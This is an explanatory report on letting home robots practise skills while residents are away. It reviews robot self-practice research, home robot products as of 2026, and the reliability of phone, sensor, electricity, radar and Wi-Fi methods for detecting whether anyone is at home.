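# Scheduling home robots to practise when residents are detected as away

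## What robot self-practice is, and why an empty home is proposed for it

In self-practice, a robot repeats or tries out actions to improve its skills, without a person having asked for the result. For example, a household robot that keeps missing the dishwasher slot might load the same plate forty times in an afternoon to get better at it. This practice is slow and noisy, and some attempts go wrong. One proposal therefore confines it to the absence window, the period between the last person leaving the home and the first person entering it, with phones or sensors signalling when to start and stop.

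Robot vacuums already clean when residents are detected as away. Researchers and companies have mostly worked on robot self-practice and on detecting when residents are away separately.

### Attempt, check, update, reset

Loading a dishwasher is a good example because it is harder than it looks. According to *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, a post by Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, the racks allow errors of only about a centimetre, many of the items are slippery or fragile, and every load is different.

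Suppose a robot is learning to stand a dinner plate in the lower rack of a dishwasher. It starts with a policy, the rule that turns what its cameras and joints register into movement. It attempts the task with a particular grip, angle and speed. A check on whether the plate is standing in the slot then determines the reward, a number that scores the attempt (in the simplest case, 1 for success and 0 for failure). A learning algorithm updates the policy so that choices resembling the successful ones become more likely. Before the next attempt, somebody or something has to do a reset, which means returning the robot and objects to a starting state, in this case with the plate back on the counter.

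In most laboratory work, people or special equipment have scored the robot's attempts and reset the scene between them. In *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) argued that a robot without this help has to learn from its own sensors, score its own attempts, and keep practising without anyone resetting the scene. They gave the system photographs of the finished task and trained a classifier to tell success from failure. In a kitchen, that would mean a few pictures of a properly loaded rack.

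Learning was harder without resets in a simulated task where a three-fingered hand had to move an object into position. With exact object positions and a hand-written reward, the learner needed about 200,000 samples when the scene reset after each episode and about 500,000 when it did not. When it worked from camera images without resets, it never reached the target. Part of the difficulty was that an object near its goal tends to stay there, so the robot sees few other situations. A home robot would have the same problem if it left its practice plate in the rack.

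A robot that arrives with usable skills needs far fewer attempts. In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Kumar, Silver and colleagues (2024) split the time of Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, into "task time", when a person has given it a goal, and "free time", when it chooses its own actions. In free time the robot picks a skill, plans its way to a state where it can try that skill, tries it with chosen settings, and records whether it worked. It periodically updates the policy that chooses the settings, while the basic movements stay fixed. Nobody resets the room, so the robot may have to chain together up to 19 skills before it can practise one sweep of toys into a bin.

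The main contribution of that work is the rule for picking what to practise. Kumar and colleagues define a skill's competence, *c*, as its expected rate of success, and they estimate the chance that a whole plan works by multiplying the competences along it:

P(plan succeeds) = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

In an invented example, a robot loading the dishwasher succeeds at opening the door 95% of the time, pulling out the rack 90%, grasping the plate 90%, and standing it in the slot 50%. The whole plan then succeeds about 38% of the time. Raising the last skill to 60% would raise the plan's success rate to 46%, while opening the door perfectly would raise it only to about 41%, so the robot should practise standing the plate in the slot.

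The rule in *Practice Makes Perfect* chooses a skill to practise by predicting how much another try would improve it and how much that improvement would help with the tasks people set. Always practising the weakest skill would be simpler, but it can waste the entire session. The robot may keep failing at a slot that a bent prong has made impossible to use, or practise handling champagne flutes in a household that owns none.

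Kumar and colleagues tested practice on a real robot, running five independent trials on each of two tasks. Each trial took one to three hours of robot time. In one task, the robot had to make a ball rest on a slanted table, which was possible only if it placed a ring there first. Average success rose from zero to 80% after 240 skill executions. In the other, clearing toys into a bin, it rose from 53% to 93% after 120 and then stayed level. These percentages are coarse because each trial's score rests on only three test tasks. The researchers also made the tasks easier by using low tables and a 3D-printed handle that helped the robot grab the brush, according to MIT EECS's *Helping robots practice skills independently to adapt to unfamiliar environments*. Still, residents are ordinarily away for about a few hours at a time, so the proposal is worth taking seriously.

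### Practising a skill and exploring out of curiosity

A robot can also explore without being given a chore or a goal. Its exploration is then driven by intrinsic motivation, an internal reward for novelty or learning progress that engineers often call curiosity. The robot might discover that the cutlery basket lifts out, or that the detergent drawer clicks.

In simulation, Kumar and colleagues compared their rule with one modelled on the curiosity literature, under which the robot practises whichever skill is expected to improve most, whether or not any task calls for it. The robot learned more slowly under the curiosity-style rule. Under Kumar and colleagues' rule, it also adapted its practice to what the household wanted. When they changed the goal from putting away two toys to putting away one, the robot stopped practising sweeping and practised dropping the toy straight into the bin.

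Curiosity can still help a robot practise. When nobody resets the scene between attempts, the robot may encounter too little variety. Zhu and colleagues addressed this by alternating two controllers, one that pursued the goal and one that was rewarded only for reaching unfamiliar states. The second controller kept rearranging the scene, so the first learned to succeed from many starting points.

Having a robot seek out unfamiliar states is an elegant technique in a laboratory with a sturdy object. In a kitchen, however, a shattering glass is also an unfamiliar state, and the robot cannot undo it by itself. Danfei Xu, a Georgia Tech roboticist quoted by MIT EECS, makes the general point that letting robots explore without guidance can be very slow and can have unintended consequences. In an empty home, practising a named skill with known objects is more defensible than unguided exploration.

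### Why practise in the home at all

Homes vary so much that a manufacturer may not be able to rely on doing the practising elsewhere and shipping the result. *π0.5* (2025), a post from Physical Intelligence, which builds control models for robots, treats generalisation as the biggest challenge in robotics because every home holds different objects in different places. A policy that has loaded a thousand dishwashers may still have had no practice with one whose lower rack sticks and whose owner has oversized pasta bowls.

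Simulation is the cheapest substitute, since mistakes there don't break real plates. 1X (2026), which makes the humanoid home robot NEO, trains in NVIDIA's simulators with many learning runs in parallel. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a whole-body movement controller that the company built from over 1,000 hours of human motion data and reinforcement learning in simulation. Balance and gait carry over well from one house to another, but simulation doesn't prepare a robot for the sticking rack unless somebody has modelled it.

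On company premises, robots can practise with real plates and real friction, and staff can step in. 1X sent early robots from its factory to its own laboratory and to what it calls internal home testing. A human operator can also guide a robot remotely in the customer's own kitchen, and the session provides training data, but this requires hourly paid labour and lets a stranger see inside the home.

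The alternative that advanced most in 2026 is broad pretraining on recordings of people. Figure's earlier system, Helix 02, could unload a dishwasher, but according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) it depended on data from the same places where the robot would later work. Its successor, Helix 2.5, was tested in 30 unfamiliar homes with no data from any of them. It completed 56% of its trials, against 9% for an otherwise identical model without the pretraining. If that success rate keeps rising, robots will have less need to practise in the home. The other 44% of trials failed, and because Figure kept the model fixed throughout, the test could not show whether an afternoon's practice in the same living room would have prevented some of those failures. Self-practice will most likely serve as a final stage of training that refines skills the robot learned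 elsewhere.

### The case for an empty home, and the trouble with it

Robots practise largely by attempting tasks they may fail, and some failures are forceful. 1X's *NEO* product page lists the robot's weight as 66 pounds (30 kilograms) and its hand speed as up to 8 metres per second. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports that in an early press trial, NEO nearly toppled while closing a dishwasher, even though a person was steering it. 1X gives the robot a soft body to reduce the risk of injury, and practising in an empty kitchen removes the risk of it falling on someone.

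Practising in an empty home also avoids startling or disturbing anyone. The NEO page lists the robot's own noise at 22 decibels, which is very quiet, but putting dishes into a steel rack forty times would be much noisier. The practice is also less likely to be interrupted, because nobody needs the kitchen or takes the practice plate to eat from.

The problem is that the person the robot could hurt is also the person who could help it. A resident in the next room can right a fallen robot, mop up, or press the stop button. Roboticists call it an intervention when a person frees, corrects or resets the robot, and much of the research implicitly depends on someone being available to do it. Kumar and colleagues' method, for example, assumes that the robot can never get permanently stuck, which a real kitchen does not guarantee.

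An empty home lowers some risks and raises others. A Gulf News article about Helix 2.5 lists children, pets, stairs, fragile items, hot appliances and unpredictable human behaviour as things a home robot must cope with. When residents are out, the robot no longer has to cope with children or unpredictable adults, but the pets, stairs, fragile items and hot appliances remain. A small mishap at nine in the morning could also keep getting worse until someone comes home at six.

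A remote operator could fill part of the gap, but the connection can also fail, as happened with one of the cleaning robots described below. The case for practice also depends on the home being empty. In a false absence, the system judges the home empty while somebody is, for example, asleep upstairs, and that person is left with a practising robot without knowing that it has started.

The case for letting a robot practise in an empty home depends heavily on the task. It looks strong for folding towels and weak for handling wine glasses. Dishwasher tasks fall somewhere between, which suggests starting with plastic plates.

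### Home robots in late 2026

No home robot yet does general housework reliably on its own. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, finds in its 2026 review that autonomous navigation is in commercial use, but automation of most household tasks is not.

NEO is the closest to a consumer product. Market Business News reported in October 2026 that 1X was taking orders at $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. Owners set a schedule of chores, and the robot does the basic ones itself. For chores it has not learned, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset guides the robot remotely. SMARTmania reports that the employee can connect only after the owner admits them by voice or phone, and that the light rings at the robot's ears change colour while a human is in control.

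Fortune (2025) noted that NEO performed none of its tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it in 2025. 1X has since begun factory production. Employees got priority for the first weeks' robots, to try at home, and in November 2026 SMARTmania reported that deliveries to American customers were still expected before the end of the year.

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, sends humanoid robots to clean homes by the visit. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes a pilot programme open to 1,000 households, with robots that cost $50,000 each to build. Human pilots control the robots remotely for jobs such as making beds and folding laundry, and recordings of this work train the models that Tau hopes will replace the pilots. By November the company had completed a couple of hundred cleanings and said its robot could vacuum and mop without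 help, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026).

On the reporter's first visit in that test, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early. The company blamed heat, which had shut down the remote pilot's equipment. On the second visit, the robot cleaned, but it knocked things over and left taps dripping, which a resident at home could have fixed within seconds.

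Figure's Helix 2.5 is the strongest demonstration of autonomy. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed, and a trial succeeded only if it completed the whole task. According to Infobae, tidying meant putting 13 to 15 toys into a basket at no more than a minute each, and towels had to be folded in under three minutes with the corners within an inch of each other. If a person stepped in for safety, the trial failed. Леви's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, reports 237 successes in 420 attempts. Toys, towels and bedding are hard to damage, and nothing in the test could shatter or flood. Figure cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved, Market Business News reports.

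A brief search in late 2026 found no sign that any of the three, or any other maker, sells a robot that schedules self-practice for when residents are away, though it may have missed a product. NEO's product page lists a chore schedule and scheduled expert sessions but does not mention practising while residents are out.

The closest claim also comes from 1X, which announced in January 2026 that a new model lets NEO "collect its own data" and master new abilities autonomously. The motive, according to a technical post (1X, 2026), is that teaching robots simple tasks the usual way takes tens of thousands of hours of expensive robot data. According to SMARTmania, the robot generates a short video of how the task should look and converts it into movement, which takes about twelve seconds of computing for five seconds of motion. The claim is about where training data comes from and leaves open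 whether anyone should be at home while the robot gathers it.

### From departure to report

A robot that practised only in an empty home would have to get through seven steps, here with the dishwasher as the task:

1. Detect absence. Phones, sensors or the use of household devices suggest that the last resident has left.
2. Confirm. The system looks for evidence that somebody is still inside, such as a guest or a sleeping teenager, before anything moves.
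3. Forecast. It estimates how long the home will stay empty and picks practice that fits, perhaps twenty attempts with a plastic plate.
4. Practise. The robot attempts, checks and updates, and resets the scene itself.
5. Stop. When time runs out or somebody comes back early, the robot ends its motion in a way that leaves itself, the plate and the kitchen harmless.
6. Restore. The plate goes back in the cupboard, the rack slides in and the dishwasher door closes.
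7. Report. The residents learn what the robot practised, whether it improved, and what it broke.

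## Detecting departure and return by phone

Absence detection usually starts with phones, because most adults take one when they go out and phones already track their own location. Normally, each phone would report that it has left the area around the home, an app would pass the report on, and a household rule would combine the reports from several phones into a "home" or "away" status for the robot. Each stage adds delay and its own kinds of error.

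### From position to event

A phone estimates its position from satellites (GPS), mobile masts and nearby Wi-Fi networks. GPS works well outdoors, but its signal is poor inside buildings and the receiver drains the battery, as Shevchenko and Reips (2023) explain in *Geofencing in location-based behavioral research*. Masts give only a rough position. To locate itself by Wi-Fi, the phone detects nearby networks and looks up the recorded positions of their access points.

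iPhones rely almost entirely on Wi-Fi to detect when their owners leave and return home, explains Kevin Elliott, an Apple engineer, in *Unexpected Immediate Delivery of Multiple UNLocationTrigger Notifications*, a thread on Apple's developer forum. Elliott adds that the phone also learns which network it spends 8 to 12 hours a day on, mostly idle while its owner sleeps, and can then recognise home from that network alone. Google's Home app rarely uses GPS either, according to a Google troubleshooting page, and does so mainly when a phone has been out of touch for two days.

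The app gives the operating system a geofence, a virtual boundary defined by a latitude, a longitude and a radius. The operating system monitors the boundary even when the app is closed, and wakes the app when the phone crosses it. On Android, the app can ask to be notified of entry, exit and dwell (staying inside for a set time). The app therefore learns little beyond which side of the boundary the phone is on. This is good for privacy, but it also means that if a phone stops reporting, its last recorded state stays in place.

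### The limits that Apple and Google document

A geofence has to be much larger than a house. Google's guide for Android developers, *Create and monitor geofences*, recommends a minimum radius of 100 to 150 metres. Position is usually accurate to 20 to 50 metres where Wi-Fi is available, but the error can reach several kilometres where it isn't. On the Apple forum, a developer who had set 50 metres was told to try 150 to 200, and the code example in Apple's *Monitoring the user's proximity to geographic regions* uses 200. A 150-metre radius covers about seven hectares, which on most streets includes many neighbouring homes.

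Reports also arrive late. On Android the delay is usually under two minutes, but it averages two to three minutes when the system restricts background apps and can reach six when the phone has been still. An iPhone reports a crossing only after it has moved a minimum distance past the boundary and stayed there for at least 20 seconds. Apple's *Region Monitoring and iBeacon*, a guide last updated in 2016, tells developers to assume this distance is about 200 metres when testing. Apple's *startMonitoring(for:)* gives an average delay of three to five minutes or less, though that text dates from the iPhone 4S.

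When an exit report is late, the robot loses a few minutes of practice. A late entry report is worse, because someone who drives home can be in the kitchen before the report arrives.

Dwell time can make this worse if a developer uses it carelessly. Google recommends it to stop a phone from triggering alerts every time its owner drives past a place. In a home with a practising robot, it would delay the alert that somebody is back. A wait is useful after residents leave, for example ten minutes outside the fence before practice begins, but the app has to time that itself.

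Battery saving adds further delay. An Android developer can choose to check for crossings only once every five minutes to save power, and Shevchenko and Reips note that some Android phones automatically postpone or shut down background tasks.

The resident has to let the app use location at all times, and on an iPhone also has to leave Background App Refresh on, or the system won't wake the app. When an Android phone restarts, it discards the app's geofences until the app registers them again. An iPhone that restarts doesn't monitor geofences until its owner unlocks it, so if it restarts in somebody's bag on the way home, the robot may get no warning.

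### How well geofences work when people test them

Shevchenko and Reips, psychologists at the University of Konstanz, tested geofences as a way of sending people surveys at particular places. In one of their three studies, two testers walked a town-centre route past 15 fences with radii of 10, 50 and 100 metres. One carried an iPhone and the other a Nokia running Android, and a GPS watch recorded when they crossed each boundary. Notifications arrived in 69% of the 120 tests. The rate was low partly because many fences were smaller than the platforms recommend.

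Exit notifications came an average of 178 seconds after the tester crossed the fence, by which time the tester was 132 metres past it. The slowest took more than nine minutes. On entry, the iPhone's notification came an average of 55 seconds before the crossing, and the Nokia's 146 seconds after it. An early entry notification would give a robot time to put down a plate. The test used only one phone of each kind, and the result depends on brands and settings that robot makers don't control.

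In another study, closer to ordinary life, 58 students spent two weeks carrying their own phones with an app that used a 200-metre geofence around the university. Together they reported being there on 308 days. The app sent at least one entry notification on 215 of those days (70%) and at least one exit notification on only 54 (18%).

The exit figure is probably too pessimistic. The researchers' app discarded an exit notification if the phone was already more than 200 metres beyond the fence, and a bus at 30 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 24 seconds. The campus may also have been a difficult place to test. Elliott says large sites with their own Wi-Fi networks can cause errors when staff move access points without updating their recorded positions. Detection should work better at a home, where the phone can recognise the Wi-Fi network it uses every night.

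Even so, the entry figure is worrying. A day counted as a success if it had at least one notification, and almost a third of the days had none. If a robot relied on entry events to stop, it would keep practising with a person in the house each time an event was missed.

The students also reported what they were doing when notifications arrived. Of 89 exit notifications, 79 came while the student was leaving, but six came while the student was entering. Those six are few, and the students may have misjudged some of them, but in a home each would have wrongly indicated to the robot that the home was empty just as somebody walked in.

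### Home Wi-Fi and Bluetooth

Another approach is to check whether the phone is on the home network. Android Authority reported that Google added this to its Home app in version 3.39. Joining the chosen network counts towards "home", and dropping off it counts towards "away". A home network covers a much smaller area than a geofence, so a resident visiting a friend down the road is no longer mistaken for being at home.

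Joining the home network is a poor sign of arrival, though. Yang, He and colleagues (2017), in *A Time Localization System in Smart Home Using Hierarchical Structure*, found that many phones connected only after their owners had been inside for a while. They built a detector that worked without a connection, using the presence of the home network among those in range, sudden changes in signal strength and in the number of visible networks, and accelerometer readings consistent with somebody standing at a door. Their system also learned how long the journey home took from each access point on the way, and estimated arrival times with a median accuracy of 70 seconds. That is good enough for warming a room, but a robot holding a knife needs faster detection.

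A phone losing its Wi-Fi connection is also weak evidence that its owner has left. If the router restarts, every phone in the house disconnects at once, and a system that relied on Wi-Fi alone would record the whole family as away.

Bluetooth covers an even smaller area. *NeedForHeat DataGear* (ter Hofte and van Ravenzwaaij, 2025) describes a box used in heating research that sits in Dutch living rooms and counts how many people are at home. Each household member pairs a phone with the box once. About every ten minutes, the box sends a request to each paired phone and counts the replies, ignoring all other phones. This works only while the phone's Bluetooth is on. Missing someone for ten minutes hardly matters for heating research, but a robot practising with plates could handle several in that time.

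The roles can also be reversed, so that the phone listens for a small Bluetooth beacon in the home. Elliott recommends beacons to businesses that want to detect arrivals, because a beacon shows that a phone is nearby without anyone having to work out the phone's coordinates.

None of these radio methods reliably shows which side of the front door a person is on. Carter, Avrahami and Tokunaga (2019), in *Using Inaudible Audio to Improve Indoor-Localization- and Proximity-Aware Intelligent Applications*, note that the difference between the two sides is smaller than the usual error. They added ultrasound, which a closed door blocks. With one phone fixed beside a door and another carried around, 87% of the ultrasonic messages got through when both phones were on the same side, and none of 1,440 got through when they were on opposite sides of a shut door. With the door open, up to 27% got through.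 A phone in a bag often went undetected, even in the same room. Ultrasound could help detect arrivals more accurately if the person arriving has a phone with the right software.

### Last out, first in

According to Google's *Learn about presence-based automations*, the Google Home app switches a household to "away" when the last registered phone leaves and back to "home" when the first one returns.

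This rule is cautious about departures, and more so in larger households. In an invented example where each phone's exit goes unreported one time in ten, independently of the others, the system switches to "away" 81% of the time when two residents go out and 66% of the time when four do. But the rule doesn't protect against missed returns. If each phone's entry also goes unreported one time in ten, a resident who comes home alone goes unnoticed one time in ten, however many phones are registered.

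The rule also counts phones rather than people, which causes most of the remaining failures. The table assumes that the other residents have gone out with working phones and that a silent phone keeps its last geofence state.

| Situation | Geofence | Bluetooth polling from inside the home |
|---|---|---|
| Resident goes out and leaves the phone behind | False presence | False presence |
| Phone goes flat at home and its owner stays in | Correct | False absence |
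| Phone goes flat at home and its owner goes out | False presence | Correct |
| Phone goes flat while its owner is out, and the owner comes home | False absence | False absence |
| Child or guest without a registered phone stays in | False absence | False absence |
| Resident who declines to take part stays in | False absence | False absence |
| Resident is in the garden with the phone | "Home", which is the safe answer | False absence if the phone is out of range |
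| Resident is next door with the phone | False presence | Usually correct, but the resident may be back within a minute |

False presence, when the system treats an empty house as occupied, mostly wastes time, and a robot can lose an afternoon of practice. Google gives the example of somebody who owns two phones and leaves the work phone at home, which keeps the whole house set to "home". Mysa's *Away Won't Trigger With Several People Sharing*, a help page from a thermostat maker, describes the same problem. It can also happen when nobody has left a phone behind. In *Google Home won't switch to away*, a user called the93owner complained that the app had logged both of the household's phones as away and still didn't switch.

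Elliott recalls a developer whose phone appeared to stay at home during a drive of more than three hours. The phone was in a bag under a car seat, with no GPS or mobile signal, beside a portable hotspot whose recorded position was the developer's house.

Position errors can also produce false absences. The developer who started the Apple thread was working in Moscow, where disrupted GPS can make a motionless phone appear to jump 20 to 40 kilometres. If that happened to the only registered phone in a house, the system could mark the resident as away while they were still at home.

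People without a registered phone are a more common and more serious problem. Google's *Learn about presence sensing & how to manage your data* describes a household in which only one resident has enrolled a phone and no other device helps to detect people. When that resident leaves, the "away" automation turns off the lights on everybody still at home. They can turn the lights back on, but if the automation also started a robot with arms, they would find it moving about in a dark kitchen.

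Phone detection can still miss people after the household registers on the day the robot arrives. Young children often have no phone, and guests are unlikely to install an app for one weekend. Google's *Change presence-based automations settings* also lets each resident switch off their own phone's location sharing at any time. The resident most likely to do so is a teenager who doesn't want to be tracked, and who is also fairly likely to be asleep at home at eleven in the morning, when the system could wrongly treat the home as empty.

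A safer rule would count any known resident as home unless there is fresh evidence that they have left. It would cover flat batteries and withdrawn permission, but if one resident never shares a location, the robot never practises. Many households would find that annoying and press the resident to share. The rule also doesn't cover guests, because the system has no record of them. Years ago, according to Techlicious, Google's smart-home brand Nest combined phone location with the sensors in its products, partly because not everybody in a home has a smartphone.

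### Google's warning, applied to a robot with arms

Google tells users that automations are for convenience and not for uses where safety or security depends on them. It warns users against setting up any automation that could hurt somebody by not starting or not stopping when it should. Every automation relies on the home's internet connection and on services run by Google and other manufacturers, any of which may be down, and Google accepts no responsibility for the consequences.

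Google's warning matters far more for a robot as heavy and fast as NEO than for a lamp or a thermostat. If an automation fails to stop such a robot when a child comes home from school, the robot could hurt the child, and Google tells people not to set up automations with that kind of risk. The warning doesn't mention automations that start when they shouldn't, such as when the system wrongly detects that everyone is away, but the same reasoning applies.

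Using Google's own presence state wouldn't solve this problem for a robot maker. Developers can read whether a home is marked "home" or "away" through Google's *AreaPresenceStateTrait*, but only for use in automations. That state could still be wrong because of a missed crossing or an unregistered guest, and the robot couldn't tell when this had happened.

Phone presence can still be useful as a veto, so the robot should not practise while a registered phone is at home. If no phones are at home, the robot should look for people in other ways before it starts. If it loses its connection to the presence service, it should stop practising, because it can no longer learn that somebody has come back. Even when all registered phones are away, the robot should attempt only what would be safe with somebody standing in the doorway. For example, it could fold towels slowly if it halts when its cameras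 detect a person, but it should not practise with a cast-iron pan.

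## Detecting people with sensors in the house

Sensors installed in the house can detect guests, small children and anyone else without a registered phone. Most of these sensors respond to activity, such as crossing a room or switching on a kettle, and the system classes the home as empty once they have detected nothing for a while. This method fails when someone is at home but doing very little.

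### Motion, doors and household devices

Burglar alarms mostly use passive infrared (PIR) sensors, which respond to heat moving across their field of view. The alarm maker SimpliSafe explains in *Roomba sets off my motion sensor every time* that it calibrates its sensor to ignore smaller heat sources, such as small pets. A PIR sensor reacts quickly to somebody walking past, but it covers only one room and easily misses a person who sits still. Chen, Barker and colleagues (2013) point out in *Non-Intrusive Occupancy Monitoring using Smart Meters* that it also needs careful placement, because pets and events outside a window can set it off.

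A door contact uses a magnet and a switch to detect when a door opens. It responds at once but doesn't show who went through, or in which direction. The last resident may have left for work, or taken in a parcel and gone back to bed. A smart lock can also record whose code opened the door, but not how many people followed. If a motion sensor fires after the front door has closed, somebody is probably still inside. If no motion sensor fires, the house may be empty or the person may be lying down.

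Google lets users choose among thermostats, a smart lock, speakers, televisions and game consoles as inputs to its home-or-away status. It counts touches, voice commands, media playback and volume changes as signs of presence. A voice command is strong evidence that somebody is in the room, but silence is weak evidence that the room is empty. Media playback can also be misleading, since a television left on for a dog can be mistaken for one that a person is watching.

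Some Amazon Echo speakers also detect people by emitting ultrasound and picking up its reflections with their microphones. According to Amazon's *What Is Presence Detection?*, this is meant for major motion such as walking, though some models can detect a person who is sitting and reading. Amazon warns that curtains, fans, air vents and pets can trigger it by mistake. On two Echo Show models from 2025, the button that turns off the microphones and camera also turns off presence detection, so if a resident presses it for privacy, the robot has one less source of evidence about whether anyone is home.

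### Carbon dioxide

People breathe out carbon dioxide whether they are awake or asleep, so a CO₂ sensor can detect somebody who never moves, but it responds slowly. In an invented example, a resting person adds 15 litres of CO₂ an hour to a closed bedroom of 30 cubic metres. Without ventilation, the concentration rises by 500 parts per million (ppm) an hour, so a detector that needs a rise of 50 ppm takes six minutes to detect the person. In an open-plan space of 150 cubic metres, it takes half an hour. An open window can keep the concentration too low for the sensor to detect the person at all. The gas lingers after people leave, so the sensor is also slow to register departures.

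Farjadnia, Eshkofti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizability of Learning-based Occupancy Detection in Residential Buildings (extended version)*, tested three statistical models in small student flats in Stockholm. The models used CO₂, its trend over 15 minutes, temperature and humidity, and two of them also used the season. In the flat where they were trained, they classified 82–84% of moments correctly, but they labelled the flat as empty for 9–12% of the time somebody was in. Without CO₂, accuracy fell to 60–71%, and the least accurate model labelled the flat as occupied all the time.

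In a second flat, two of the models dropped to about 71% accuracy and missed 15–18% of occupied time. The paper reports better results for the third model, a neural network, but those results match the ones it got in the first flat to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error. A robot maker couldn't safely assume that a model trained in one home would work in another, especially since these flats were small and usually had one tenant.

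### Electricity use

Many homes already have an electricity meter that could help to detect people. In non-intrusive occupancy monitoring, software infers whether anyone is home from the changes in power use when residents turn things on and off.

Chen and colleagues started from a home's average power in each minute. Over the latest 15 readings, their algorithm calculates the mean, the standard deviation (how much the readings vary) and the range between the lowest and highest. It compares each with the highest value it reached between 1 and 4 a.m. the previous night, when mostly automatic loads such as the fridge are running. The home counts as occupied if

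mean > night maximum, or standard deviation > night maximum, or range > night maximum.

Suppose a 2,000-watt kettle runs for three minutes. It raises the 15-minute mean by 400 watts. A large air conditioner could mask that increase, but the kettle also makes the readings more variable and widens their range. The algorithm then joins detections less than an hour apart, so that a short quiet spell doesn't count as an absence.

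Chen and colleagues tested this in two American homes, using residents' phone locations as the true record. In *Hybrid Transformer-RNN Architecture for Household Occupancy Detection Using Low-Resolution Smart Meter Data*, Liang and Wang (2023) trained a neural network on hourly meter readings from five Swiss households over 449 days. Accuracy alone is misleading because people are home most of the time, so always guessing "home" scores well. Scheduling a robot's practice requires knowing how often somebody is home when the system reports that nobody is. The last column gives that share, calculated from the published error rates.

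| Test | Accuracy | Always guessing "home" | "Empty" results that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, home B, summer week | 90.6% | 74.6% | 26% |
| Same study, home A, summer week | 79.1% | 83.7% | 58% |
| Same study, home A, spring week | 73.3% | 75.3% | 52% |
| Liang and Wang, five Swiss homes | 91.7% | 79.6% | about 17% |

Even in the best of these tests, somebody was at home in about one in six of the hours that the system labelled empty. That network also processed the data both forwards and backwards, so it classified earlier hours partly from later readings, which a robot would not have when deciding whether to start practising.

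In *Occupancy Detection Based on Electricity Consumption* (2023), Brilland, Matheron and colleagues looked for vacant periods in French meter data recorded every 30 minutes. That interval is too long to detect someone as they come through the door. More detailed data can give higher scores. *Power Management in Smart Residential Building with Deep Learning Model* (2022) reports scores of 95.7–98.4% in simulations with data from appliances, lighting, heating and sensors in 50 homes, but few households meter every appliance.

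Quiet periods cause many of the errors. On one day in home A, residents used switches and appliances about 12 times an hour, and the longest gap between uses was 58 minutes, while they watched television. A two-hour nap would leave a longer gap. *GREEND* (Monacchi, Egarter and colleagues, 2014) also describes the method as rather inaccurate when residents are inactive.

Batra, Baijal and colleagues (2015), in *How good is good enough?*, tried to improve on Chen and colleagues' method by removing the regular cycles of fridges and similar appliances from the electricity readings, then looking for what people had switched on. In Swiss homes, their method was 8% more accurate than Chen's in summer and 30% more accurate in winter. But occupied homes sometimes used only background electricity, and they consider this a fundamental limit for methods of this kind that work without training data.

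They also found that the night-time comparison could fail badly in a hot climate. In a flat in Delhi, the air conditioner ran mainly at night and pushed the thresholds so high that Chen and colleagues' algorithm judged the home unoccupied for most of the daytime. A robot relying on the algorithm would have started practising while the resident was home.

### Millimetre-wave radar

A millimetre-wave radar sends out very short radio waves and measures their reflections. The reflections give an object's distance and direction, and a shift in their frequency shows how fast it is moving towards or away from the sensor. To distinguish people from furniture, the software usually filters out whatever stays still, which can also remove a motionless person. According to *mmCounter* (2025), the radar couldn't detect a completely static body, but it can detect the small movements of breathing.

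How reliably a radar locates people depends heavily on how its data is processed. *Lightweight Range–Angle Imaging Based Algorithm for Quasi-Static Human Detection* (Trinh and Shaker, 2026) describes tests of a low-cost 60 GHz radar in a furnished room in a care facility, with three people standing, sitting and lying down. A standard detector located a person lying on the sofa in only 33–62% of frames, depending on who it was. The paper's method treats the radar map as a picture, keeps the brightest spots and selects the largest cluster, and it succeeded in 87–94% of frames.

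The radar took ten frames a second, so a few scattered misses wouldn't matter. A run of misses would be dangerous, and could happen if a person lay at an awkward angle behind a coffee table, for example. The test also had no recordings of an empty room, so the results don't show how often the method would detect a person who isn't there. It could do so because every frame has some brightest spots.

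Trinh, Creager and Shaker (2026), in *Doppler-Domain Respiratory Amplification for Semi-Static Human Occupancy Detection*, worked on amplifying the breathing signal, using two radars on different walls to view the room from different angles. *Reliable Quasi-Static Post-Fall Floor-Occupancy Detection Using Low-Cost Millimetre-Wave Radar* (2026) focuses on people lying almost motionless after a fall. It is especially important that a robot does not practise in a room where a resident has collapsed, since the resident may be unable to stop it.

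Radar can also count people. The *mmCounter* system can count up to three still people per square metre, although its software has to group the several breathing signals that one person may produce. The main drawback for a home is coverage, because walls block much of a 60 GHz signal. A household would realistically need a radar in every bedroom, and perhaps the bathroom.

### Wi-Fi sensing

Wi-Fi sensing detects people by the way their movement disturbs the radio signals between a router and other devices, whether or not they carry a phone. It could cover much of a home with equipment that is already there.

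Each pair of devices, or link, is sensitive mainly in a narrow zone around the straight line between them. Khamaisi and Rodrigues (2026), in *Less is More*, give the radius of this zone as

r = √(λd₁d₂ / (d₁ + d₂)),

where λ is the wavelength and d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the two devices. For a four-metre link at 2.4 GHz, the formula gives about 35 centimetres at the midpoint, though the paper itself states half a metre. A person on a sofa outside that zone changes the signal very little.

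Khamaisi and Rodrigues put nine cheap Wi-Fi boards in a real living room for 12 days in January 2026, which gave 72 links. They scored the results by AUC, the chance that the software rates a random occupied moment as more likely to be occupied than a random empty one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Single links scored 0.541, and all 72 together scored 0.489. Khamaisi and Rodrigues think that links crossing unused corners added noise that drowned out the useful ones. Better hardware might improve these scores, but they are far from the accuracies above 95% that the pair cite for standard laboratory benchmarks.

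Wi-Fi sensing has no successful commercial product, according to the paper, but that may be changing. On August 18, 2026, the American internet provider Comcast made a feature called WiFi Motion available to existing customers with advanced routers, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. TechSpot reported that there are millions of these routers. Customers have to turn the feature on themselves. According to Comcast's *WiFi Motion* page, it is not a home security service, works only where signals between the router and connected devices are strong, and has no performance guarantee.

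Comcast's Wi-Fi motion detection can ignore pets under 40 pounds (18 kilograms), but it can't always tell a large pet from a small child, according to TechRadar's *These Wi-Fi routers can help detect motion in your home*. Many four-year-olds weigh less than 40 pounds, so the setting that ignores pets could also leave a robot without a warning that a child is in the house.

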